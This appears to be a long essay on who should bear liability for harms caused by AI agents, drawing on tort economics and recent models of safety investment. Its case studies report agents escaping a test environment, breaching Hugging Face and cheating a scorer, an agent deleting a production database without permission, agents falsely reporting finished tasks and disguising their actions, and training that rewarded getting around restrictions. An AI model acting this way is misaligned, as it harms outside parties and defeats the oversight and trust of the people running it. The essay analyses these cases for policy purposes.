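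Fairness doesn't settle how a developer and a deployer should divide the cost, because both expose the shop to the risk and hope to gain from it. Calabresi treated fairness as "a veto or constraint" on attempts to reduce costs. Used that way, it could rule out leaving the loss with the shop, but the choice between the developer and the deployer would still depend on how well each can prevent harm and spread losses.

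### Whether victims can insure themselves more cheaply

The insurance argument is more vulnerable than the fairness argument because it depends on what each kind of insurance costs. Priest argued in *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* (1987) that most Americans already had health and disability insurance or public cover. Making companies liable for more injuries therefore gave few people new protection and mostly replaced cheap cover with expensive cover.

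Priest estimates that the tort system pays 2.6 times as much as consumers would choose to insure themselves for, and that the administrative costs of liability insurance are 2.75 to 5.75 times those of victims' own insurance. Geistfeld estimates that a dollar of compensation costs about 40% more through liability than through the best combination of the victim's own insurance and savings. If a victim's insurer spends 20 cents to deliver a dollar, liability insurance spends between 55 cents and $1.15 by Priest's estimate. The total cost per dollar delivered is then 29% to 79% higher, which is compatible with Geistfeld's figure.

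Suppose the twenty victims a year in the running example come at random from a large number of uninsured shops, each worth $1 million. With logarithmic utility, leaving the losses with the shops would cost about $3.9 million a year more than spreading them. By the estimates Shavell cites, it would cost at least $10 million to deliver $10 million in compensation through the liability system, so spreading alone wouldn't justify the lawsuits.

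The answer changes if an accident would almost ruin the victim. If each shop were worth only $550,000, the extra cost of leaving the losses with the shops would be about $16 million, and it might be worth compensating them even if doing so prevented no accidents.

Victims may also have less insurance than Priest's argument suggests. Health insurance doesn't cover a shop's order records. Even where insurance is available, buying a lot of it may not make sense. In one of Franzoni's examples, a person with an income of $70,000 has a 1% chance of losing $50,000, and insurance costs 30% more than the expected claims. If that person is only mildly averse to risk, they do best to insure $8,969 of the loss. Franzoni concludes that courts should award less than full compensation where victims have access to cheaper insurance, but lower awards also give injurers less reason to take care.

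Priest also objects that a company can't easily tell high-risk customers from low-risk ones. A car insurer can ask about a driver's age, mileage and record, while a car manufacturer has to charge everyone for the average driver's accidents. Suppose half of the thousand businesses supervise their agents well and have a 1% risk, and the other half have a 3% risk. If the developer charges them all $10,000, the careful ones pay twice the cost of the harm they cause. If they leave, the developer has to charge the rest $15,000. Priest cites a survey in which a quarter of the 500 largest American corporations had withdrawn products or services in response to liability.

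This problem may be smaller for AI agents than for cars, because a developer can often see how each business uses its agent and could charge riskier businesses more.

Priest also argued that making companies liable hurts poorer consumers. Damages replace lost income, so a high earner receives more than a low earner for the same injury, although both paid the same price for the product. Low earners therefore subsidise cover for high earners. This objection is much weaker when the victim is someone who didn't buy the product, because a business buying an agent is then paying for harm to others, and how much it would value the cover for itself is irrelevant. Under a flat charge, victims with large losses, such as hedge funds, would still receive more than corner shops.

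In *Assessing the Insurance Role of Tort Liability After Calabresi*, Joni Hersch and Kip Viscusi (2014) accept many of these criticisms. They list high transaction costs, correlated risks, catastrophic losses and changes in the law among the things that make liability a poor form of insurance. They still think it spreads risk usefully in many situations and may give better incentives than the alternatives. According to Marciano and Ramello's summary, they recommend combining liability with regulation, particularly for losses that insurers can't anticipate and price.

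Another proposal would have the victim's insurer spread the loss while keeping the injurer liable. *Twenty-First-Century Insurance and Loss Distribution in Tort Law* recommends allowing potential victims to transfer their legal claims to their own insurers in return for broader cover or lower premiums. The online shop's insurer would pay the shop and then sue the marketing firm or the developer. The lawsuit would still cost money, but the shop wouldn't have to wait for it to end.

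### How charging the enterprise can reduce accidents

If risk spreading alone often fails to justify liability, much of the case for enterprise liability depends on its effect on prices. In *Products Liability*, Geistfeld (1997) writes the full price of a product as *P* = *p* + *s* + *r*(*s*)*L*, where *p* is the ordinary cost of the product, *s* is spending on safety, *r*(*s*) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and *L* is the loss if one happens.

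In the running example, better training costs $2 million, or $2,000 per business, and reduces the expected harm per business from $10,000 to $5,000, which lowers the full price by $3,000. But if outsiders bear the losses, customers pay only *p* + *s*. A developer that improves its training then has to charge $2,000 more than a careless competitor and may lose customers. If developers pay for the harm, the safer one adds $7,000 to its price and the careless one adds $10,000. Customers can then choose the safer agent because it is cheaper, even if they know nothing about training.

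The higher price also leads businesses to use agents less. If 200 of the thousand businesses stop using them, the harm falls from $5 million to $4 million a year without any change to the model.

Relying on victims' own insurance wouldn't have these effects. Geistfeld notes that health insurers don't usually adjust their premiums for the products people buy, so a fully insured buyer has no financial reason to pay for a safer product. The online shop's insurer could offer a discount for passwords and backups, but it couldn't easily raise the shop's premium whenever a stranger was about to use a dangerous agent.

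Spreading losses can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents, one of the tensions Rabin identifies in enterprise liability. Whether it does depends on how the money is collected. A developer that pays for accidents and recovers the cost through its prices still gains by preventing them, because lower costs let it undercut competitors or keep more profit. It gains much less if it pays a flat insurance premium instead. Geistfeld cites a US government study which found that liability insurers in the 1970s rarely based premiums on how risky a manufacturer's products were.

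## What developers, deployers and users can each do to prevent harm

The developer, the deployer, the user and the victim have different precautions available, and each sees a different part of what the agent does.

| Party | Main precautions | Who pays, and how often | Whom they protect | What the party can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, testing, deciding whether to release | The developer, mostly once per model | Everyone the model's agents might harm | Its own training methods, and many customers' agents if they run on its servers |
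| Deployer | Limits on access, approval steps, logs, monitoring | Each deployer, for as long as it runs the agent | People its own agents might harm | What the agent can reach, and what it does there |
| User | Clear instructions, checking the results | Each user, for every task | People affected by that task | The purpose of the task, and what the agent reports |
| Victim | Passwords, backups, software updates, alerts | Each possible victim, all the time | The victim, against human intruders as well as agents | Its own systems, but not the agents that may reach them |

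Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe how the first two parties share control. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave. The companies behind the models had shaped the agents through training and built-in limits, while the people running them chose their written instructions, permissions and settings. Those people let the agents run any command and rewrite their own instructions. The researchers documented eleven cases of failure, including agents that obeyed strangers, disclosed private information and took destructive actions. Tighter permissions could have prevented some of this without any change to the models. (The study doesn't show how common such failures are, because the researchers were looking for them.)

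Checking an agent's work is also harder than it sounds. Several agents in the study reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. One had no tool for deleting an email that contained a secret, so it disabled its own email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. To find out what happened, a user has to inspect the system itself, which takes more time and skill than reading the agent's report.

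Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, argues that the developer is generally the cheapest cost avoider, because it chooses the data, training and safeguards, and nobody else can easily find or fix a flaw in the model. He would hold users responsible when they understand the risk, such as a doctor who knows how often a diagnostic tool is wrong. He also cites the developer's ability to spread costs through its prices as a reason to hold it liable, though that is an argument for the risk spreader rule. His case is convincing for flaws in the model but weaker for accidents that depend on what the deployer let the agent access.

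### Why training is a fixed cost and supervision is not

As in the running example, a developer pays for training once and every customer benefits, while each business pays for its own supervision. Mistakes in training also reach every customer. After the July 2026 break-in described below, OpenAI reviewed how it had trained the main model involved and found that some training tasks had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. One agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high score. In one training run, agents probed systems outside their task increasingly often. No deployer could have seen or corrected these problems during training.

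Human supervision can cost each deployer far more than the $4,000 a year assumed in that example. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per working day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. At $60 an hour, checking them all costs $100 a day, or $25,000 a year. That is more than the $10,000 of harm each business's agent can be expected to cause in a year. An agent ten times as fast would need nearly 17 hours of checking a day.

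Checking only the actions that could do serious damage is much cheaper. If the agent stops for approval before the ten actions a day that are irreversible or affect outsiders, checking costs $1,250 a year. When an accident costs $500,000, this pays for itself if it lowers the yearly risk of one by a quarter of a percentage point. But something has to pick out those ten actions reliably, and *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) raises the possibility that people will start approving them without reading them.

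Longer tasks are also harder to supervise. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful step in any hour, a one-hour task is almost always safe, but a 200-hour task has an 18% chance of at least one harmful step. The risk may grow even faster in practice. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in the misconduct that led to the break-in when it let them work longer, and that they often turned to less acceptable methods as they went on.

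Software can take over some of the checking. OpenAI offers its customers a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission, then blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary tests, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI examined. As with training, the developer builds an automatic reviewer once for everyone, although each review still uses some computing power. A deployer may then depend on the same company for both the agent and the reviewer.

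### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, as both developer and deployer, was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and turned off some safeguards so the tests would show the models' full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat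 it.

Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI could have removed them cheaply. But some might only have been difficult, and by removing those, OpenAI would have missed when a model became able to solve them.

OpenAI also had several chances to intervene. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On June 27 a security alert led staff to another misbehaving evaluation run, but they decided they didn't need to stop it. In early July agents overloaded a shared software service, and OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on July 7. The next day,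 agents began using a different flaw to reach the internet.

A proper investigation in May or June might have prevented the attack, and would have taken some staff time and delayed the tests. Stopping the June run might not have prevented it, because the attack came from later runs. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. When OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers' agents use, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level.

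If these figures are right, some very cheap measures would have prevented most of the danger. But OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards, and it already knew what to look for. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the questions that the outside researchers had not agreed to examine.

Other parties could also have helped prevent the harm. Some Hugging Face users had left login credentials where anyone could find them. Hugging Face's own systems had flaws, which the company has since fixed, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The intrusion into its main systems started on a Saturday, and the company has also arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day. These measures are worth having anyway because they stop human criminals too. But OpenAI was almost certainly the cheapest cost avoider, because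 it had one test environment to secure, while every company on the internet was a possible victim.

OpenAI was both the developer and the deployer in this accident, but information still didn't reach the staff who needed it. In early July, the managers responsible for responding to incidents didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, although other staff had seen agents using one in May. Making a single company pay for all the harm gives it a reason to fix this problem, but doesn't ensure that it will.

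### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, was running a coding agent from another company, Cursor, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Euronews (2026) reported that the agent was doing a routine task when it tried to fix a problem by deleting PocketOS's database without asking anyone. The deletion took about nine seconds, and PocketOS was out of action for more than 30 hours.

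The car rental companies were PocketOS's customers, but the people who had booked cars through them had no contract with PocketOS. According to Information Age, the latest backup PocketOS could recover at first was three months old, so more recent bookings disappeared. Railway, which hosted the database, later helped clear up what had happened, and Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the data had been restored.

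PocketOS could have prevented the loss by keeping a backup somewhere else and by not leaving a powerful credential where the agent could find it. Both precautions are cheap, but the founder said he hadn't known they were necessary. In a post copied on Readwise, he wrote that the company would never have stored the credential if it had known the credential could delete live data. He also hadn't realised that Railway kept the backups with the data. The Daily WTF, a website about programming mistakes, pointed out that Railway offered only a few broad types of credential, but said this was all the more reason to guard them carefully.

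Anthropic and Cursor could have made the agent less likely to delete things without permission. Afterwards the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The list isn't reliable evidence of why the agent acted, but it suggests that written rules are a poor substitute for a technical limit the agent can't ignore.

The cheapest precaution may have been Railway's to take. Customers who deleted data through its website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but Abdelwahab explained on the company's blog that deletions by a program took effect immediately. By May 1, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour delay to these deletions. It already had the feature, and the change protects every customer against faulty scripts as well as AI agents. A court that considered only the developer, the deployer and the user would overlook this precaution.

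Railway was also involved in a case where the user seems to have been the main cause. Waqas (2026), in *Railway Engineer Admits Running AI Agents Against Rival Cloud Platform*, reported in November that a Railway engineer had tested AI agents on Primcloud, a competitor. Primcloud's founder said the agents had looked for customers' secrets and scanned its network, though no data was lost. Companies do hire people to test their security, so a model may struggle to tell whether the target has agreed, but the engineer could have asked Primcloud for permission.

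### Assigning liability by who shaped the agent's plan

Yao's June 2026 paper proposes that courts settle cases like these by reading the log of what the person and the agent did and finding where the agent departed from its assigned task. The outcome would depend on who planned the harmful step.

If a person controlled every step, the AI was just a tool, and ordinary product law applies. If a person set the goal and the agent chose how to reach it, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom should therefore pay, though a user who knowingly granted that freedom may share the blame. If a person acted on an AI's advice, Yao would divide the fault according to how clearly the system showed its uncertainty and sources. If the agent pursued an aim that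 nobody gave it, the developer should be strictly liable for a defective design.

To sort the cases, a court would ask four questions about the harmful step:

- Had a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of recorded steps connect that goal to the harm?
- Did the agent have permission for the step?
- Was the step high-risk, for instance because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and did the agent take it without asking?

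In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao treats this as an unauthorised way of pursuing an authorised goal, so a general request for meetings shouldn't make the man responsible for the sponsorship. In another case, an agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Its operator had let it write blog posts and hadn't read this one. Yao would consider how much freedom the operator had knowingly given the agent, but thinks the main liability may fall on a developer or deployer whose system could publish such claims without review.

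By this reasoning, the marketing firm's employee probably wouldn't have to pay for the online shop's lost records, because the employee asked only for prices. That seems right, and it avoids making someone pay just for being nearest the accident. But Yao often names "the developer or deployer" together, which doesn't settle which of the two should pay. The party that shaped the plan may also not be the one that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Railway had no influence over what the PocketOS agent was trying to do, but it could have made the deletion reversible.

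The proposal depends on good logs, and the companies most likely to be sued usually control them. Yao recognises this conflict of interest and would require records that nobody can secretly alter. If a company's logs were missing or incomplete, a court could assume that the missing records would have counted against the company, or make the company prove that it wasn't responsible. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could protect itself by recording less.

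An assumption against the defendant would still leave victims to find out whose agent harmed them. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. Fortune (2026) reported that the public learned which software service the agents had exploited only when OpenAI named it. A small shop might never discover whose agent had wiped its records, and would then have no one to sue.

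Even complete logs can be hard to use. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Their roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that they relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents often made mistakes. In about 7% of the transcripts they assessed, the agents being studied had disguised some of their own actions, though only in small tests. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential details from the published findings, but the researchers said they had noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. Few courts could afford an investigation like that for a $500,000 loss. The Decoder reported that soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and before these findings came out, METR urged AI companies to record such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the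 most serious ones.

### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer of such an open-weight model can train and test it carefully and decide whether to release it. After release, the developer can't monitor, correct or switch off other people's copies.

The safeguards a developer puts around a model on its own servers don't come with the weights either. When Hugging Face began to analyse the July attack, it tried leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked work involving malicious software. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes how the company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines without those restrictions. This helped Hugging Face defend itself, but an attacker could run an open-weight model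 in the same way.

Safety training comes with the weights, so every copy keeps that protection unless someone retrains the model to remove it. Later improvements don't spread as easily. Suppose the developer in the running example finds a way to halve the risk after a thousand businesses have started using its model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can update it for every business, and expected harm falls from $10 million to $5 million a year. If the businesses run their own copies and only 600 install the new version, expected harm falls to $7 million. Safety work before release and the decision not to release a dangerous model therefore matter more when the weights are open.

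A developer that gives its model away is also a poor risk spreader, since it has no price to raise. It may be unable to check whether businesses supervise their agents, and so can't offer a discount to those that do. Both rules therefore give more reason to charge the deployer than they would for a hosted model. But the deployer can't redo the original training or take back the release, so charging it for all the harm would leave the developer little reason to make the model safe before publishing it.

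## Models of how liability changes spending on alignment

Several recent economic models examine how much developers and deployers would spend on the precautions available to them if the law made them pay for harm. The models assume that both try to maximise their profits and anticipate one another's choices. They are mathematical arguments, not measurements of real companies, so they are most useful for showing which assumptions lead to which results.

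### How much safety a bigger penalty buys

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that supplies a language model to several competing deployers. The deployers might be travel agencies whose chatbots answer customers' questions. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses money through a penalty or a damaged reputation. In the basic version of the model, the developer pays nothing for accidents.

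The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The developer decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over its fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The deployers compete for customers by deciding how much to sell.

Tsoy bases the effect of training on research into how errors fall as a model gets more data. A deployer's cost per unit sold is *c* = *a* + *b*/*k*^*β*, where *k* is the total amount of safety data behind its model. This total includes the developer's data, which counts for less because it is less relevant to the deployer's work. The cost with perfect training is *a*, and *b* is the penalty for accidents from imperfect training. The exponent *β* measures how quickly those accidents fall as data increases. If *β* is 1, doubling the data halves the number of accidents.

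Let *A* be the profit a deployer loses when its unit cost rises by one, and let *λ* be the price of a unit of safety data. The deployer wants to minimise *Ab*/*k*^*β* + *λk*, its loss from accidents plus the cost of data. It should stop adding data when the next unit would save only what it costs:

*βbA*/*k*^(1+*β*) = *λ*, so *k* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

The deployer therefore wants more safety data if accidents cost more, if higher costs reduce its profits more, or if data gets cheaper. It buys whatever part of that data the developer hasn't already provided.

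With *β* = 1, the formula becomes *k* = √(*bA*/*λ*). Doubling *b* multiplies safety investment, *k*, by √2, an increase of about 41%. The rate of accidents caused by imperfect training is proportional to 1/*k*, so it falls by about 29%. A deployer that was spending $10,000 a year on safety data and losing $10,000 a year to these accidents would now spend about $14,100 and lose about $14,100, since it would have fewer accidents but each would cost twice as much. Halving the number of accidents would require quadrupling the penalty.

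If errors fall slowly as data increases, a bigger penalty has even less effect on safety. With *β* = 0.1, doubling the penalty raises investment by 88% but cuts these accidents by only 6%. The model covers only spending on more data for known methods. A penalty might prevent many more accidents if it led a developer to find a better method.

### Why the developer may invest too little

The developer's training benefits every deployer, so the return on it grows with the number of customers. With enough customers, the developer may do so much training that the deployers add nothing. But the developer earns that return only through its fees, and when it bargains over them, it gets only part of what each deployer gains from the model.

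In the running example, better training costs $2 million a year and saves a thousand deployers a total of $5 million if they pay for accidents. A developer that could capture half of the saving would earn $2.5 million and do the training, but one that could capture only 30% would earn $1.5 million and wouldn't. The deployers would be willing to pay more as a group, but each negotiates its own fee after the developer has decided how much to invest. Tsoy suggests that a government could subsidise the developer's safety work and recover part of the money by taxing the industry.

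Tsoy also finds that the developer invests more in safety when it charges the deployer a flat subscription instead of a fee for each token, a small piece of text. AI companies often charge by the token, which makes each sale more expensive for the deployer, so the deployer sells less and the two companies have less profit to share.

But extra work by the developer doesn't always make the model safer. While deployers are still adding their own data, they cut back by as much as the developer's useful contribution rises, which saves money but leaves the accident rate unchanged. Total safety investment rises only once the developer provides more than the deployers would have chosen for themselves.

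Tsoy also finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer firm can take business from its rivals. They could still spend too little, because the industry's profit leaves out any harm to outsiders that nobody has to pay for.

### When developer liability only raises fees

Tsoy extends the model by making the developer liable too. The result depends on whether the law creates new liability or divides existing liability.

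Suppose a deployer expects to pay $10,000 a year for accidents, and a new law moves $4,000 of that to the developer. The developer raises its fee by $4,000, so profits and safety investment stay the same. Shifting a legal liability to someone else through prices, fees or wages is called pass-through.

Changing who pays doesn't fix the developer's weak incentive in this model. If the developer had to pay the whole $10,000, it would still invest too little, because the deployers could see that a safer AI model lowered the developer's bill and would bargain for a share of the saving.

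By contrast, if nobody previously had to compensate outsiders, making the developer do so raises the total penalty for accidents and therefore the return on safety. But some of the new cost may come from accidents that training would not prevent. That part makes the agent less profitable, so deployers sell less and have less reason to invest.

In Tsoy's formula, investment depends on *b* multiplied by the gap between the most a customer would pay and the cost of serving that customer. If *β* = 1 and a new liability doubles *b* but narrows the gap from 50 cents to 40 cents, investment rises by 26%, compared with 41% if the gap had stayed the same. If the gap narrows to 20 cents, investment falls by 11%, but sales also fall by 60%, so the total number of preventable accidents falls by more than half. Liability can therefore reduce harm even when it lowers safety spending, because people use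 agents less.

Tsoy limits the model to frequent, fairly small errors and excludes catastrophes. The formula for data assumes that accidents decline smoothly as training increases, which may poorly describe incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The model also assumes that deployers know how much safety work the developer has done before they agree on a fee.

### Can a weak safety rule make AI less safe?

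A regulator could also require a minimum level of safety. A negligence rule has a similar effect, because a deployer that meets the standard of care owes nothing. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) found that a weak requirement can reduce safety if it applies only to deployers.

Their simplest model has one developer and one deployer. A regulator announces the requirement, and the two companies agree on how to split their revenue. The developer then builds an AI model with some level of safety, and the deployer can raise that level before selling the product. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each increase in safety costs more than the last.

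For example, let revenue be twice the final level of safety, with half going to each company. Let each company's cost be the square of the safety it adds. If the companies maximise their profits, the model gives these results:

| Requirement | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Final safety of at least 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
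| Final safety of at least 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Developer adds at least 0.6, and final safety is at least 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Without a requirement, final safety is 1.0. A requirement of 0.9 lowers it to 0.9. The developer now knows that the deployer must reach 0.9 whatever happens, so it stops investing and leaves the deployer to do all the work.

A stricter requirement on the deployer raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to keep the deployer in business and takes almost all the profit. With requirements on both, safety is higher and both companies earn more than with no rule, because the rules guarantee each company the extra investment it wants from the other.

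Laufer and colleagues find that weak rules can backfire in a wide range of cases. The main conditions are that, without the rule, the developer would have invested something and the deployer would have made a profit.

Tsoy concludes the opposite, that a minimum standard for deployers never reduces either side's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' assumptions about costs and their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, an extra unit of data always costs a deployer the same, so the deployer makes up any shortfall from the level it wants, and a standard below that level has no effect.

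The timing of the bargain also seems important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before anyone invests, so a developer that neglects safety still gets its full share. In Tsoy's model, the companies agree on a fee after the developer has invested, and one that has neglected safety has to accept less.

Tsoy's order probably fits a business that subscribes to a finished model. Laufer and colleagues' order fits a partnership that settles its terms before the model exists, or a long contract that also covers later versions. Legislators can't easily know which kind of contract companies will use, so they have reason to be wary of setting a low standard for deployers and none for developers. In Tsoy's model, however, very strict standards can make deployers give up on AI or drive the developer out of the market.

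### Safety work that customers cannot see

In *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, Hay and Spier (2005) asked who should pay when a customer using a product hurts someone else, such as when a lawnmower throws a stone into a neighbour's eye. They showed that the law should make only the customer pay if customers can afford to pay for the harm, customers can see how safe each product is, and manufacturers compete.

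A customer who must pay if the mower injures a neighbour will mow carefully and pay more for a safer mower. People for whom a mower isn't worth its full cost, including the risk to neighbours, won't buy one. In the running example, deployers that had to pay for accidents would likewise buy better training, so the developer wouldn't need to be liable.

This no longer holds if customers can't tell how safe a system is. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models an AI system that sometimes hallucinates, meaning it gives a plausible but false answer. The developer privately decides how much to spend on accuracy and sets a price. A deployer, such as an engineer, then decides whether to buy the system. If the deployer buys it, they get a recommendation, which they can pay to check, and then choose between a safe design and a riskier, more profitable one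 that may injure outsiders.

If the engineer has to pay for injuries, they check the recommendation exactly when a check is worth its cost. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it can't charge extra for an improvement nobody can see, and it keeps more of the price, whatever that is, if it doesn't invest. Engineers expect this, so they pay only for the accuracy that is already public knowledge.

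If the developer has to pay for injuries, it invests in accuracy because each improvement reduces the damages it expects to pay. It still invests somewhat too little, because it ignores what accuracy is worth to the engineer. Meanwhile, the engineer risks only their reputation, so they have less reason to check a recommendation and may follow one they would otherwise have questioned.

De Chiara and colleagues give a numerical example, restated here in dollars. The risky design earns the engineer $40,000. It has a 30% chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes outsiders $200,000 of harm and costs the engineer $40,000 in reputation. A check costs $2,000 and catches 80% of hallucinations. The AI is right whenever its information is sound, and otherwise it guesses. Their formulas give the results below. Joint profit is what the two companies have left after paying for all the harm.

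| Answers based on sound information before the developer invests | Joint profit if deployer pays | Chance of harm if deployer pays | Joint profit if developer pays | Chance of harm if developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $8,100 | 1.8% | $6,000 | 6.7% |
| 80% | $20,400 | 0.6% | $21,900 | 1.6% |
| 90% | $23,600 | 1.5% | $26,000 | 0.3% |

When the technology is poor, the engineer's checks are worth more than the developer's improvements, so the deployer should pay. As the technology improves, the checks find fewer mistakes but cost the same. In this example, the more profitable rule switches at about 65%.

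At 80%, though, developer liability produces higher profits and more accidents. Checking prevents more harm than the developer's improvements do, but it costs money and leads engineers to abandon some good designs. Joint profit is what remains after victims are compensated, so if money fully makes up for their injuries, the extra accidents are worth accepting. Geistfeld argues that damages can't compensate victims who die, so if some accidents are fatal, there is a reason to keep the deployer liable for longer.

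Above about 89% accuracy, engineers stop checking even if they have to pay for the harm, but charging the developer still improves accuracy. In the 90% row, charging the developer leads to both higher profits and fewer accidents.

De Chiara and colleagues find that when checking an AI's advice isn't worthwhile, making the developer pay for harm is always at least as good as making the deployer pay. Fast agents may reach that point sooner, and a person who has to check a fast agent's every action is probably already there. But the model is about a person who decides whether to follow an AI's advice, so it fits an agent that stops for approval better than one that works alone.

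Better supervision can also weaken a developer's incentive to improve accuracy. Some engineers care enough about their reputation to check for hallucinations even if the developer is liable. If they catch 80% of them, the developer gains only a fifth as much from improving accuracy as it would without checks, so it may choose an inefficiently low level of accuracy. A deployer's automatic reviewer could have the same effect.

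De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer pays if the deployer checked the AI's work, and the deployer pays otherwise. This rule gives both a reason to take care and leaves fewer situations in which charging the deployer alone is best. It is similar to the earlier rule that let a developer recover money from deployers that failed to supervise.

The conditional rule has two drawbacks. First, a court needs reliable proof that the deployer checked, and sometimes proof of what the check found. Second, once the AI is so accurate that nobody checks it, the developer owes nothing and stops investing. If a court could tell when checks are worth their cost, it could avoid the second problem by requiring them only then.

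A developer can also volunteer to pay. In 2023, Microsoft promised to protect paying customers from copyright claims over what its AI software produced. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and give the company a reason to prevent infringements. But customers value the promise only if the law would otherwise make them pay, so developers don't need to offer it when outsiders have to bear their own losses.

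### Agents with too much freedom

The models so far treat an AI system's autonomy as fixed. In Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* (2024), the company chooses both how autonomous its product is and how much to spend on research and development. They study semi-autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, which can cause ordinary accidents but might also cause harm too large for anyone to realistically pay for in full.

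In one model, making the company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can curb excessive autonomy, which can leave society better off even if it reduces spending on research.

Suppose an AI agent can either ask a person for approval or act alone. Acting alone is worth an extra $9,000 a year to the customer but causes an extra $5,000 a year of ordinary harm. It also adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of a $6 billion disaster, which is $6,000 a year of expected harm. The total expected harm of $11,000 is greater than the benefit, so the agent should ask for approval.

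If the developer could pay only $1 billion towards the disaster, it would count that risk as $1,000 a year. Its expected bill would be $6,000, so it would sell the agent that acts alone. If courts doubled the damages for ordinary accidents, its expected bill would rise to $11,000 and it would choose the safer agent. The extra damages make up for the part of the disaster's cost that the developer couldn't pay.

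In the same example, liability gives the developer too little incentive to do research that reduces only the risk of disaster. Research that halved both risks would save society $5,500 a year per agent. Under double damages, it would save the developer the same amount, so the developer would have the right incentive to do it. But research that halved only the risk of disaster would save society $3,000 and the developer just $500. Raising the damages for ordinary accidents further wouldn't help, because this research doesn't prevent any of them.

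Chen and Hua also conclude that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of autonomy and of research that reduces AI's general risk, but not of research aimed at extreme risks. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, they add that regulation limiting extreme risks can work better than liability.

This matters for alignment because some of the most important work is meant to prevent rare, very large failures. Extra damages for ordinary accidents are also a crude substitute for liability for disasters. An agent that often deletes customers' files but could never cause a disaster would face double damages too, and might disappear from the market even though it was worth having. Extra damages work best if the agents that cause the most ordinary accidents are also the most likely to cause a disaster.

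### When the choice of payer matters

Tsoy finds that dividing liability differently between the developer and the deployer changes only the fees, while De Chiara and colleagues find that it can change how safe the AI is. The results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what each side can see. In Tsoy's model, deployers know how much the developer has invested, and when both are liable, they bargain over the deployer's safety work as well as the fee. De Chiara and colleagues show that if the AI's accuracy were public, making the deployer pay for harm would give everyone the right incentives, much as in Hay and Spier's model.

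In the running example, the total cost can rise when deployers pay for accidents but can't see the developer's safety work. If supervision costs each deployer $4,000 and deployers can see how well the developer trained its model, they will pay for better training, and the total will be $7 million a year. If they can't see this, the developer won't do the better training, the deployers will supervise instead, and the total will be $9 million. Making the developer liable brings the total back to $7 million.

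Charging the deployers can also be cheaper than charging the developer, as it was in the earlier example when supervision cost only $1,000. So when the law can charge only one party, it should generally charge the one whose hidden precautions are worth more. Independent testing of models would make the choice less important by letting deployers see what they are buying.

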